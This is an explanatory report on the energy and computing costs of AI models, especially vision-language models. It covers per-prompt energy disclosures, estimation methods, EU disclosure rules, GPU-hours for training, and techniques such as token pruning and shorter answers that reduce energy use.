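Google reports the impact of manufacturing hardware separately, as carbon emissions. A median prompt causes about 0.033 grams of carbon dioxide emissions, 0.010 from making the chips and servers and 0.023 from electricity. The electricity figure uses a rate of 94 grams per kilowatt-hour, which Google's purchases of clean energy lower. At 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, the rate Google gives for the grids its data centres use, the electricity would cause 0.083 grams.

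Other companies have disclosed less. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT prompt uses about 0.34 watt-hours, but did not explain how OpenAI measured this or what the figure included. The French company Mistral published carbon and water figures for a 400-token answer. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) independently estimates that a reply from a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model, which Google's estimate excludes.

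### No published figure for images or video

Google's figure covers only text prompts. Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025) reported that it also left out image and video generation. Savannah Goodman of Google explained that people had asked most often about text, and that there was little agreement on how to measure even text prompts.

No large provider appears to have published a figure for image or video input since then. In September 2026, Heatmap's *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* reported that no AI company had even published how its own models compare in energy use. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) calls on providers to release figures for each type of task that outsiders can verify. These would include a figure for questions about images.

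The closest available comparison is between Google's figure for the chip energy Gemini uses per text prompt, 0.14 watt-hours or about 500 joules, and measurements of open-weight models on image requests. Qwen3-VL-8B used about 47 joules per request on a busy server, and Qwen3-VL-235B used at most about 100. The open models used less energy on a picture and a question than Gemini used on text alone. This doesn't show that pictures take little energy in Gemini, because Google has not published the size of its models or the length of their answers, and its figure averages over quiet hours as well as busy ones.

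### Converting joules on a chip into watt-hours in a data centre

A chip measurement can be scaled up to a whole data centre if the chip's share of the total is known. Take the 105 joules that LLaVA-OneVision used to read one picture on an A100:

- 105 J ÷ 3,600 = 0.029 Wh on the chip;
- 0.029 Wh ÷ 0.58 = 0.050 Wh for the data centre, if the chip uses 58% of the total, as in Google's service.

Elsworth and colleagues list two other rules for estimating total energy from GPU energy. The AI Energy Score, a project that rates models by the GPU energy they use, suggests adding 30% for the rest of the server and assuming a PUE of 1.2. MIT Technology Review doubled the GPU energy.

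| Rule | Multiplier | Energy to read the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Chip only | 1 | 0.029 Wh |
| AI Energy Score | 1.3 × 1.2 = 1.56 | 0.046 Wh |
| Google's shares | 1 ÷ 0.58 = 1.72 | 0.050 Wh |
| MIT Technology Review | 2 | 0.058 Wh |

The results are fairly close but only illustrative, because all three rules come from work on text. Google's 58% describes its own TPU chips in a large, well-run fleet, whereas the 105 joules comes from one NVIDIA chip handling one request at a time. With images, the CPU does more of the work, so the chip's share is probably lower and the true total higher. A company running a few servers would also have more idle time and a higher PUE than Google.

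The 105 joules also excludes the energy used to generate the answer. Adding 0.05 watt-hours to Google's 0.24 would not give the energy of a Gemini question with a photograph attached, because the two numbers come from different models, chips and years.

### Estimating closed models from open ones

Outsiders can't directly measure the energy use of a closed model, which runs only on servers its developer owns or rents. On 29 September 2026 the Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company, released CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range), a method for estimating it. Its researchers first measured the power use of more than 20 open models, with 20 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, on known hardware. In more than 2,400 test runs, they varied the chips, the batch size and how they split each model between chips. They then matched each closed model to the open models whose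 performance most resembled it, and used those models' power measurements to estimate a range of energy per token.

The estimates differ more than 30-fold between models on the same task. In about one in five comparisons between two models, the cheaper one had the higher estimated energy use, so price is an imperfect guide to energy use. For a given model, a typical session with an AI agent used 27 times as much energy as a typical chat.

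CLEER's first version, which Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* labels "CLEER-Text-0926", covers text. Its workloads are chat conversations and coding sessions, so it can't show what an image adds. Extending it to images would take more than adding new tests, because the rules that set an image's token count differ between models, and outsiders can't observe the work of a closed model's vision encoder.

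The matching step is weak even for text. A closed model may answer quickly because it is small, or because its owner gives it more chips or puts fewer requests in each batch, and these cases use very different amounts of energy. The dashboard also assigns the same number of tokens to every model, so it understates the energy used by models that write longer answers than others.

Some results depend on assumptions about the data centre. The dashboard uses a default PUE of 1.45, a US average, which users can change. The default gives a total a third higher than Google's 1.09 would for the same servers.

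The Gemini estimates can't independently check Google's figures. No accessible tool measures the energy use of Google's TPUs, so the researchers started from Google's own published chip energy and adjusted it for the speed of each Gemini model. For the other companies, nobody can test the estimates until the companies release data. Boris Gamazaychikov, who heads the Sustainable AI Group, told Heatmap that providers who think the numbers are wrong should prove it with their own data.

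Steunou and colleagues reviewed 125 papers on making video models more efficient, published up to August 2026, and none of the methods came with an energy measurement. The papers instead report FLOPs, token counts, latency or memory use. The FLOP counts aren't all comparable, because two of the methods count only the language model's prefill, while another includes the vision encoder.

### The energy of sending the video

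Google left data-centre networking out of its figure because it uses a negligible amount of energy for a text prompt. A text prompt is usually a few hundred bytes, but a phone photograph can be several million. Dandekar, Rahman and Schulz-Zander (2025), in *E2E energy monitoring for AI inference in mobile networks*, measured the network's energy use when the input is video. They streamed pictures of boxes on a conveyor belt over a private 5G network to an A100 GPU running Qwen2.5-VL or Gemma 3 models. The stream was 4 megabits a second, typical for a monitoring camera, and the model answered a question about it every 5 seconds for an hour.

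For simple questions answered in one or two words, the network used about as much energy as the Qwen2.5-VL models. The Gemma 3 models used about four times as much as Qwen2.5-VL. For longer descriptions, the network used 20 to 30% as much as the larger models. Choosing Qwen2.5-VL over Gemma 3 and halving the data rate together cut total energy use by up to 68% for simple questions. For longer descriptions, these changes saved almost nothing except with the smaller models.

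The camera sent 50 frames a second but the model processed only 1.6 of them, so for each question the network carried 250 frames and the model used about eight. A camera that selected the frames before sending them could transmit far less video.

The comparison probably overstates the network's share of the total. The researchers included part of the power the radio equipment draws regardless of traffic in the video stream's energy use, but left out the GPU's idle power. They also ran a single camera on a private network and assumed that the rest of the network's energy grows in proportion to the data sent. On the other hand, they left out the signalling that manages connections, which they estimated uses about 10% as much energy as carrying the data.

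The network can account for a larger share of carbon emissions than of energy use. When the data centre was assumed to run on renewable power (25 grams of emissions per kilowatt-hour) and the network on a mixed supply (215 grams), the network caused 60 to 89% of the emissions. That result depends heavily on the assumed difference between the two supplies.

### What the EU requires developers to document

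The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption. *VERA* (2026), a study of how organisations can comply with the Act, places this requirement in Annex XI, which also covers the computation used in training. According to the Green Software Foundation, an industry group, the documents go to regulators, not the public, and the law sets no standard method for measuring energy use. The rule also does not require separate figures for text, images and video.

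Lawyers disagree about whether the documentation rules cover the energy a model uses when it answers requests. *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI* (2026) interprets the rules as mainly covering development, which would leave out much of a popular model's energy use. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024) proposes an interpretation that would include the energy used to answer requests.

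The Commission's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, has also caused a dispute. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the EU's ombudsman in October 2025 that the code excuses providers who lack energy data, although the law does not. Lagodinsky argues that this makes the duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*, 2025). The ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in February 2026 and closed it on 8 October by encouraging the Commission to meet the Act's aims on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

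Progress on a common method has been slow. An internal European Commission document from early 2026 lowered the priority of the method for estimating energy (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*). The Commission did consult on a measurement framework and a possible energy label for AI, and the consultation covered both training and use (Digital Watch, *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*).

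Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (2026) found that the documentation for 33 of 39 language models still gave no figure for training energy that month. Providers that had signed the code of practice were only slightly more open overall, and were no more open about energy data.

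A separate proposal from September 2026 would require data centres to disclose their energy and water use and carry a sustainability label (Holt, 2026, *The EU will force data centers to disclose their energy and water*). A label for a whole site would not show how much energy any one model uses, or how much more it uses when a request includes a picture.

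## What does it take to train a vision-language model?

A team that starts from an existing vision encoder and language model can build a capable 8-billion-parameter VLM in roughly 11,000 GPU-hours. Training those two parts takes far more, since a large vision encoder can need hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours and a 32-billion-parameter language model about a million. Adapting a finished VLM to a new task often takes fewer than 20 GPU-hours. Published figures usually cover only one of these jobs and leave out earlier failed attempts.

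### The usual route

Most developers start with an image encoder already trained on captioned pictures. In the most common training method, the encoder turns each picture into a vector and a small text model does the same for each caption. Training adjusts both models so that a picture's vector becomes similar to its caption's vector and different from those of other captions.

The number of patches per picture largely determines how much computing this stage takes. *OpenVision 2* (2025) tested two shortcuts on an encoder for 224-pixel images, which learns by helping a text model write captions. One passes only some of the visual tokens to the text model, and the other does most of the training on smaller images. Together they cut the training time on the same set of Google chips from 217 hours to 55. Using smaller images alone cut it to 67.

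The developer then trains the connector while keeping the parameters of the encoder and the language model fixed. In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025), this step took 40 minutes on four H100s, or 2.7 GPU-hours, for LLaVA-1.5. The connector is tiny and the training set is small, with 558,000 pictures. But the corrections must pass backwards through the whole language model to reach the connector, so the chip must store the model's intermediate results for every visual token, even though the model's parameters don't change.

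Next, the developer tunes the model on pictures with questions and answers, usually adjusting the language model too. For LLaVA-1.5 this took 8.5 hours on eight H100s, or 68 GPU-hours. Newer models add a much larger stage before this one. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) trained all the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model on 85 million pictures with captions. This took 3.7 days on 128 A800 GPUs (a version of the A100 for the Chinese market), or about 11,400 GPU-hours. The tuning stage then used 22 million examples.

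The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each question, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. This is slow because the chip has to generate every answer token by token while keeping the visual tokens in the cache, then run the whole sequence through the model again to adjust the parameters.

*InternVL3.5* (2025) compares the cost of several methods on an 8-billion-parameter model. The score is an average over seven tests of visual reasoning.

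| Method | GPU-hours | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 53.6 |
| Learning from answers written earlier | about 300 | 56.3 |
| Learning from new answers, one round | about 5,500 | 57.3 |
| Learning from new answers, two rounds | about 11,000 | 58.2 |
| Earlier answers, then one round of new ones | about 5,800 | 60.3 |

The 300 GPU-hours probably don't include writing the earlier answers, which the team reused from an existing collection. The combined method used only about 70,000 questions in its round of new answers, yet it took half as many GPU-hours as LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 needed for 85 million captioned pictures.

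### What long videos add

During training, the chip must keep intermediate results for every token until the backward pass has used them. Developers save memory by keeping only a few of these results and recomputing the rest when needed, which adds about a third to the arithmetic. *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) notes that the original LLaVA used this method. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 also uses it.

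Even if training keeps only one vector per layer for each token, a model with the dimensions of Llama 3-8B stores about 262 kilobytes per token, twice as much as its KV cache would. A sequence of 36,864 tokens needs 9.7 gigabytes, in addition to the memory for the parameters and the optimizer state used to update them.

*Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of open VLMs trained at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. The encoder cuts each frame into 27 by 27 patches, and the connector merges them in blocks of three by three, leaving 81 visual tokens per frame. In the main tuning stage, a video had at most 128 frames (10,368 visual tokens), and a sequence held up to 16,384 tokens. The final stage used the longest sequences, with up to 384 frames per video (31,104 visual tokens), or about three minutes at two frames a second.

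For that final stage, the team had to split each example across eight GPUs, which also shared the work of encoding the frames. Because of the extra work, they limited the stage to 2,000 steps, compared with 30,000 for the main one. Their models trail the best open-weight ones on long videos. Clark and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of open training data and partly to a lack of computing power for more training on long sequences.

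Longer sequences also take more arithmetic per token. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), a small text model of 259 million parameters took 28 GPU-hours to train on sequences of 512 tokens and 83 GPU-hours on sequences of 32,000. Most of the increase came beyond 8,000 tokens. In a larger, wider model, the increase would start at greater lengths.

Training on video also requires storing much more data, and moving much more of it to the GPU, than training on text. After resizing, 384 frames of 378 by 378 pixels take 165 megabytes, whereas a text sequence with the same number of tokens takes about 150 kilobytes. At 4 megabits a second, the rate of an ordinary monitoring camera, the original files for a million three-minute clips fill about 90 terabytes. Developers usually keep these files compressed and decompress them during training, so a slow CPU can leave the GPUs idle, as it does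 on a server that answers questions.

Clark and colleagues reduced wasted computation by packing several short examples into one sequence instead of filling the gaps with blanks. They also attached all the questions about a video to a single copy of its visual tokens, and blocked attention between the questions. An average sequence held 3.8 examples with four sets of questions or captions each, so it replaced about 15 separate sequences.

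### Training on text and images together from the start

A language model trained the usual way to handle pictures can lose some of its skill with text. Clark and colleagues guard against this by making 10% of their first training stage text only. Other developers mix text and images throughout a much longer stage. *InternVL3.5* calls this native pre-training, and its models beat the Qwen3 language models they started from on most tests of text. The team also credits better text data and reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing.

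Those models still began with Qwen3's trained parameters. Moonshot AI goes further with Kimi K3, training its encoder from scratch alongside the language model. A developer who does this must also pay to train the language model. As a rough guide, the first phase of training the 32-billion-parameter text-only model in *Olmo 3* (2025) covered 5.5 trillion tokens and took about 977,000 GPU-hours (9.5 days on 512 H100s, then 35 days on 1,024). InternVL3.5's tuning data, by comparison, comes to about 130 billion tokens.

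Visual tokens add the same memory, sequence-length and data-handling demands in joint training, but for much longer. Their share of the cost is harder to separate because the model learns to handle text and visual input in the same run.

### Estimating the energy

Few developers meter the electricity a training run uses. Researchers usually estimate it afterwards:

energy = GPU-hours × average power per GPU × overhead

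Most estimates use the data centre's PUE as the overhead.

Researchers at Meta and several French institutes published CAPI, an image encoder with 300 million parameters, in February 2025. It learns from pictures alone. Training hides 65% of each picture's patches, and the encoder helps predict which group of similar patches each hidden one belongs to. In *Cluster and Predict Latent Patches for Improved Masked Image Modeling*, Darcet, Baldassarre and colleagues (2025) report that one training run took 180 hours on 32 A100 GPUs, or 5,763 GPU-hours, and used 2,651 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity.

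Dividing the energy by the GPU-hours gives 460 watts per GPU, although an A100's rated maximum is 400. The numbers match exactly with an overhead of 15%:

5,763 hours × 0.4 kilowatts × 1.15 = 2,651 kWh

The figure therefore looks like an estimate from rated power plus overhead, even though Darcet and colleagues describe it as covering only the GPUs.

Average power is the weakest part of such estimates. In *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) measured servers with eight H100s during training. Even heavy training drew, on average, no more than 76% of each server's rated maximum of 10.2 kilowatts. Estimates based on rated power were off by 27 to 37%, and a model based on the amount of arithmetic by about 11%.

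Estimates based only on the GPUs' rated power can instead be too low, because they leave out the rest of the server. *DINOv3* (2025) estimates that training Meta's 7-billion-parameter encoder of the same name took 47 megawatt-hours (MWh; one is 1,000 kWh), multiplying 61,440 GPU-hours by 700 watts and a PUE of 1.1. An eight-GPU server running at 76% of its rated power draws 970 watts per GPU, which would raise the total to 65 MWh.

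### The final run and the whole project

The whole CAPI project used 3.75 million GPU-hours, about 650 times as many as the main training run. At the same energy per GPU-hour, that is about 1,700 MWh. The paper lists 28 models, most of them trained for a fifth as many steps as the main model. Even if each had taken as long as the main run, together they would account for 161,000 GPU-hours, or 4% of the total. Darcet and colleagues don't break down the rest, but it presumably went to experiments that aren't in the paper.

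Other encoders show a large gap too. The table combines figures from *DINOv3* and from *DINOv2* (2023), which describes an earlier Meta encoder.

| Encoder | Learns from | GPU-hours for one run | Energy for one run | GPU-hours for the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPI | Pictures alone | 5,763 (A100) | 2.7 MWh | 3.75 million |
| DINOv2 ViT-g | Pictures alone | 22,016 (A100) | 9.7 MWh | about 4.8 million |
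| DINOv3 | Pictures alone | 61,440 (H100) | 47 MWh | about 9 million |
| OpenCLIP ViT-G | Captions | – | 119 MWh | – |
| MetaCLIP ViT-G | Captions | 368,640 (A100) | 160 MWh | – |

The DINOv2 project used about 220 times as many GPU-hours as one training run of its main model, and the DINOv3 project used about 150 times as many. These totals include any other models the teams trained, so the ratios are only a rough measure of waste.

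The gap between reported and total computing can be smaller when a team builds on ready-made parts. *Text as Partial Constraint* (2026), a study of image and text encoders, used 2,800 to 3,200 A100-hours for all its reported experiments and about 3,600 in total, including pilot runs and failed versions. Its ratio of total to reported computing would be lower than CAPI's anyway, because it compares the total with every published experiment, while CAPI's compares it with one run.

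The cost of the final training run is a fair estimate of what someone would pay to repeat a recipe that already works, but a poor guide to the cost of finding that recipe. For one tuning stage, the Olmo 3 team tried four settings in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. Together they took about 37,000 GPU-hours, and counting only one run would leave out three-quarters of that total. The same problem affects the best-known cost figure in the field, $5.576 million for the text model DeepSeek V3, which *Olmo 3* cites as an example of converting GPU-hours into a single dollar figure.

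Figures for the final training run also leave out the parts that a team reuses. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* describes its models as built "entirely from scratch" on a $16,000 budget, but the language model is Alibaba's Qwen3, and the encoder had already been trained on 450 million images. The budget works out to $1.41 per GPU-hour of the main training stage, so it can't have paid for much else. It probably didn't cover captioning the 85 million pictures, which the team did with another model. In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence*, a caption took 0.2 seconds on one GPU. At that speed, 85 million captions would take about 4,700 GPU-hours, or 40% of the main training time.

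### What developers have disclosed

The table lists disclosures from 2025 and 2026 for open VLMs, from smallest to largest. Numbers are GPU-hours unless marked otherwise, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Model | Parameters | Connector | Main training and tuning | Reinforcement learning | Total or budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run by Brown and colleagues | up to 4 billion | – | – | – | 2.9 × 10²² FLOPs, including reused parts |
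| LLaVA-1.5, retrained in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence* | 7 or 13 billion | 2.7 (H100) | 68 (H100) | none | – |
| *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* | 8 billion | – | about 11,400 (A800), before final tuning | – | $16,000 |
| *InternVL3.5*, small version | 8 billion | – | – | about 5,800 | – |
| *InternVL3.5*, largest version | 241 billion | – | – | – | – |

None of the rows includes energy, but the formula gives a rough estimate for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5. If each chip drew 400 watts, the GPUs used about 4.5 MWh in the main training stage, or about 5 MWh with 10% overhead. The GPU energy alone would be enough for Qwen3-VL-8B to answer about 350 million questions about pictures, at the 47 joules per request it used on the busy server.

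GPU-hours leave out human work, which can be considerable. Clark and colleagues wanted to make their data without showing the videos to a closed VLM, so people described 104,000 videos aloud and wrote 140,000 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model, drafted the answers from a written caption of each video, and people accepted each answer or had the model refine it. Many competing open-weight models learn from text that closed VLMs produced, and their GPU-hours do not include the computing used to produce it.

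The companies with the strongest models disclose the least. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* notes that these companies keep their training data and code private, and Clark and colleagues found that even the strongest open-weight models are often released without their data or recipe. Newkirk and colleagues write that information about large training runs has become scarce as efficient operation has become a competitive advantage. The August 2026 review of 39 language models found no training-energy figure for 33 of them, which suggests that disclosure has not improved. Without the number of GPU-hours and the type of chip, outsiders can't apply the formula, and they can't count the abandoned runs.

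### Adapting an existing model

Most users of open VLMs adjust a finished model on a few thousand examples of their own task instead of training one from its parts. One cheap way to do this is to add an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, and train only that. The table compares the cost of such jobs with the cost of training a VLM.

| Job | Starting point | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise British wildlife in photographs (*Standing on Open Shoulders*, 2026) | Image encoder | 0.7 |
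| Train one experimental version of a VLM (*Cosine Misleads*, 2026) | Existing VLM | 5 to 12 (H100) |
| Reduce invented details in answers (*ReLoop*, 2025) | LLaVA-1.5 | 6 to 20 (A100) |
| Teach a model to decline some questions (*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, 2026) | VLM with 7 or 8 billion parameters | 19 to 22 |
| Reinforcement learning on 35,000 samples (*Vision-Zero*, 2025) | Existing VLM | 167 (A100) |
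| Build an 8-billion-parameter VLM | Encoder and language model | about 11,400 (A800) |
| Train a large encoder on captions | Nothing | 368,640 (A100) |
| Train a 32-billion-parameter text model | Nothing | about 977,000 (H100) |

GPU-hours on different chips are not equivalent, but the differences are small compared with the more than million-fold range in GPU-hours. At the $1.41 an hour implied by LLaVA-OneVision-1.5's budget, 20 GPU-hours would cost $28. Reinforcement learning can cost more because the model's answers have to be scored. *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter VLM on 13,000 medical questions for $193 to $215, including about 107,000 calls to a paid model that graded the answers.

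Each run on the full data in the wildlife project took 44 minutes, used a measured 0.19 kWh of GPU energy, and fitted in 3.8 gigabytes of memory. Adjusting a whole VLM needs much more memory. The methods compared in *ReLoop* for LLaVA-1.5 used roughly 48 to 70 gigabytes per GPU.

Testing a model can take as much GPU time as training it. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, the Qwen2.5-VL-7B run spent 5.7 GPU-hours on the main training steps and 12.9 on writing answers to test questions. The InternVL3-8B run spent 10.2 GPU-hours on the main training steps and 7.2 on test answers.

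Adapting a model takes a lot of computing when the new task is far from what it already does. *MolmoAct2* (2026) describes a model that reads camera images and controls robots. Its pre-training took 5,760 H100-hours, and a second stage took 2,304. Fine-tuning it on each major dataset took another 1,152 to 2,304 H100-hours, at least 50 times as much as teaching a VLM to decline a question.

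## How far can the cost be cut, and what is lost?

Each method of saving energy acts on one stage of a request, so the saving depends on how much energy that stage uses. Removing three-quarters of a VLM's visual tokens often lowers its scores on multiple-choice tests by only a point or two, but the energy saved ranges from almost nothing to about half of the request's total. Shorter answers can save more. Most published results are given in FLOPs or seconds, not joules, and developers sometimes use the savings to process longer videos or run bigger models.

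### Choosing frames

Software usually samples a video at even intervals. A frame selector scores many candidate frames, often with a small model that compares each one with the question, and passes on the most relevant. Steunou and colleagues collected results for selectors that each feed about 64 frames to LLaVA-Video-7B. On LongVideoBench, a test with questions about long videos, evenly spaced frames gave 58.9% accuracy and the best selector, TSPO, gave 63.9%. On Video-MME, a test of 900 videos of mixed length, TSPO raised accuracy only from 64.4% to 65.5%. Selectors help most when the question is about something that appears in few frames.

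A frame selector saves computation only if it matches the accuracy of 64 evenly spaced frames with fewer frames. If the model still processes 64, the selector just adds work. VideoITG matches that accuracy with 32 frames, which halves the number of visual tokens, but its selector has 8 billion parameters and adds 0.61 seconds when scanning 512 candidate frames. ReFoCUS needs 9 seconds and 428 trillion FLOPs for 512 frames, about as much arithmetic as an 8-billion-parameter model needs to prefill 33 pictures at 720p. Frame-Voyager runs the vision encoder on every candidate before it chooses, and it took 27.6% longer than sampling frames evenly. A selector that chooses frames based on the question must also run again for every new question.

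Dropping frames without such care can greatly reduce accuracy. When Li and colleagues cut the input to a trained version of Qwen3.6-27B from 768 frames to 192, its score on hour-long videos fell by 8.7 points.

### Lighter vision encoders

Some models spend most of their prompt-processing time encoding the image. On the Jetson Thor board, Duan and colleagues found that Gemma-3-4B took 0.12 seconds to prefill a short text prompt and about 1.4 seconds longer when the prompt included an image. They attribute the extra time to slow visual encoding. Discarding image tokens after encoding would barely shorten that delay.

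Developers can build a smaller encoder that also produces fewer tokens. According to Steunou and colleagues, FastVLM shrinks the grid of patches early and produces its first output token 85 times faster than a small LLaVA-OneVision model on images of 1,152 by 1,152 pixels. Its encoder is only 3.4 times smaller, so most of the speedup probably comes from sending far fewer tokens to the language model.

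An encoder can also skip repeated work. ToMe merges similar patches between the encoder's layers, which more than doubled the speed of one large video encoder for a 0.2 to 0.3% drop in accuracy. CoPE-VideoLM fully encodes only the few frames that the compressed file stores whole. For the rest, a small network processes the file's record of what moved and changed. ResidualViT reuses tokens from earlier frames, which cuts the work per frame by 53 to 56% but loses up to 1.7 points on a test of finding moments in a video. Many of these tests measured recognition or search, so the loss could differ for a VLM that answers questions.

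### Merging or discarding visual tokens

The largest group of methods shortens the token sequence after the encoder has run. Some keep only the tokens that receive the most attention, some merge tokens that barely change from one frame to the next, and some do both. The table gives results that Steunou and colleagues collected for LLaVA-OneVision-7B with 32 frames. Accuracy is averaged over four video tests and given as a percentage of the full model's average.

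| Method | Accuracy with 25% of tokens | Accuracy with 10% of tokens | Prefill FLOPs left (25%, 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HoliTom, merges across frames | 100.7% | 99.1% | 17.4%, 6.9% |
| PruneVid, merges across frames | 98.6% | 96.9% | 21.3%, 8.3% |
| VisionZip, treats each frame separately | 99.7% | 91.6% | 21.3%, 8.3% |

The choice of method hardly matters here when a quarter of the tokens are kept, but when only a tenth are kept, the methods that use the repetition between frames perform much better.

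All four tests are multiple-choice. Steunou and colleagues point out that a model can often pick the right option from coarse cues, whereas a caption or an exact time needs finer detail, so a cut that seems harmless on these tests may do harm on other tasks. Losses can appear even on multiple-choice tests. Discarding 75% of the video tokens lowered the score of Li and colleagues' trained model by 8.8 points on lecture videos, perhaps because slides contain small text.

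StateKV, a method from Eyzaguirre and colleagues, keeps every token but limits which ones each new frame can attend to. It carries a fixed-size store of tokens from frame to frame, 4,096 in the main tests, and updates it after each frame by keeping the tokens that received the most attention. Accuracy fell by about a point on average across seven models, though Qwen3-VL-8B lost 2.4 points on Video-MME and 4.4 on another long-video test. The method reduces the computation needed for prefill but not for decoding, because the model still reads the whole video's KV cache as it generates text.

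### The ceiling on savings from discarding tokens

Zhan and colleagues worked out the most that any such method can save. They split the energy of a request in two:

total energy = prefill energy + decoding energy

Suppose that the answer keeps its length and that each output token uses the same energy as before. Discarding visual tokens then affects only the first term. It removes at most the same fraction of prefill energy, because prefill also processes the text of the request. Dividing by the total gives

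share of energy saved ≤ fraction of visual tokens discarded × (prefill energy ÷ total energy)

InternVL3-1B used 291 joules to describe a 448-pixel image on the Jetson Orin NX, of which 27 went to prefill. Removing every visual token could therefore save no more than about 10% of the energy. The table gives the bounds for all four models.

| Model | Most that removing all visual tokens can save |
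|---|---|
| InternVL3-1B | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4% |
| InternVL3-8B | 3% |

Real savings would be even smaller, because the two-part split includes the vision encoder's work in prefill, and most of these methods don't reduce that work.

The ceiling on savings rises when prefill takes a larger share of the energy, as with large images, short answers and busy servers. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the ceiling reaches 54% with an 896-pixel image and more than 90% with a one-word answer. If a 600-token answer takes 90 joules on a full server, as estimated earlier, LLaVA-OneVision's 96 joules of prefill would be about half of the request's energy.

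One of the assumptions does not hold for long video. The chip rereads the video's tokens at every decoding step, so discarding some of them reduces the chip time needed for each output token. According to the decode-time equation, discarding three-quarters of 45,000 video tokens would shorten each step by about two-thirds in a very large batch, but by only about 4% when the chip is handling a single request.

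Removing the visual input early may also make responses longer. When Li and colleagues hid a lecture video after the first 64 output tokens, the average response grew from 3,425 tokens to 5,344 and accuracy fell by 14 points. In other responses where the video was hidden early, the model spent its time searching for details it could no longer access.

### Hiding the video after taking notes

In Li and colleagues' LookAway method, the model writes timestamped notes on what the question requires and calls a tool that hides the video's part of the KV cache. It then reasons from its notes and the question.

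Qwen3.6-27B finished its notes after a median of 169 to 200 tokens. Hiding the video from then on cut its modelled decoding cost to 12 to 13% of the cost with the video in view, and lowered accuracy by 0.5 points on short films and 2.5 on lectures. The notes account for much of the retained accuracy. Hiding the video at the same point after ordinary reasoning lowered accuracy by 4.2 to 4.5 points, and swapping in notes about a different video lowered it by 17 to 22 points.

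These costs come from the decode-time equation, which assumes very large batches. With 32 to 160 requests in a batch, the method would still cut decoding cost to 14–22% of its original level. It doesn't reduce prefill or peak memory, because the server keeps the hidden cache for later requests to reuse.

Taking notes can use more computation than it saves when the model would otherwise have answered briefly. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking normally wrote 709 tokens per question on short films, but with notes it wrote 1,679. Decoding took 31% more computation, and accuracy fell by 4.4 points. The tests were again multiple-choice, and Li and colleagues expect that open-ended questions about fine detail may need some clips to stay visible.

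### Lowering the chip's clock speed

A GPU needs less voltage at a lower clock speed, so its power draw falls by more than its speed. The answers stay the same but take longer. Moghadampanah and colleagues lowered an A100's clock speed from 1,410 to 1,050 megahertz while it processed 32 image requests at a time.

| Stage | Energy per request | Time for the batch |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, encoding | 1.28 → 1.03 joules | 0.16 → 0.18 seconds |
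| InternVL3, prefill | 6.12 → 5.53 joules | 0.66 → 0.72 seconds |
| Qwen2.5-VL, prefill | 7.40 → 6.30 joules | 0.79 → 0.88 seconds |

Energy use fell by 10 to 20%, and time rose by 9 to 13%. Encoding, which does not keep the chip fully busy, benefited the most.

The researchers left out decoding. *DualScale* (2026), a study of text models, describes prefill as highly sensitive to clock speed and decoding as less so, because the processor spends most of decoding waiting for memory. Slowing the clock should therefore add the least time during decoding.

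On a server that gives each stage its own GPU, slowing one GPU can leave the others waiting and drawing idle power. Sun and colleagues warn that reducing power at one stage may therefore not lower the total. *Energy-Efficient Multimodal Inference Serving with Tri-serve* (2026) proposes software that slows the processor and memory clocks of any GPU waiting for another stage.

### Shorter answers

Zhan and colleagues estimate that lowering the maximum answer length from 256 to 128 tokens saves 36 to 48% of a request's energy on their four models, and that asking for a single word saves 73 to 97%. The user loses the rest of the answer, so these savings are useful only where a short reply is enough. A simple token limit can also cut the answer off mid-sentence.

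The loss is easier to measure for models that reason before answering, because the final answer takes the same form however much the model reasons. The table gives Li and colleagues' results for Qwen3.6-27B on videos they set aside for the final test. Each cell gives accuracy, followed by modelled decoding cost as a share of the cost in the first row.

| Setting | Short films | Lectures | Hour-long videos |
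|---|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning, video in view | 59.1%, 100% | 88.2%, 100% | 66.5%, 100% |
| Long reasoning, video hidden after notes | 57.5%, 12% | 86.8%, 13% | 65.5%, 16% |
| Long reasoning switched off, video in view | 58.6%, 10% | 86.8%, 20% | 66.3%, 6% |
| Trained to read less, video in view | 62.1%, 6% | 88.5%, 12% | 63.6%, 5% |
| Trained to read less, video hidden after notes | 62.3%, 4% | 87.0%, 5% | 63.7%, 2% |

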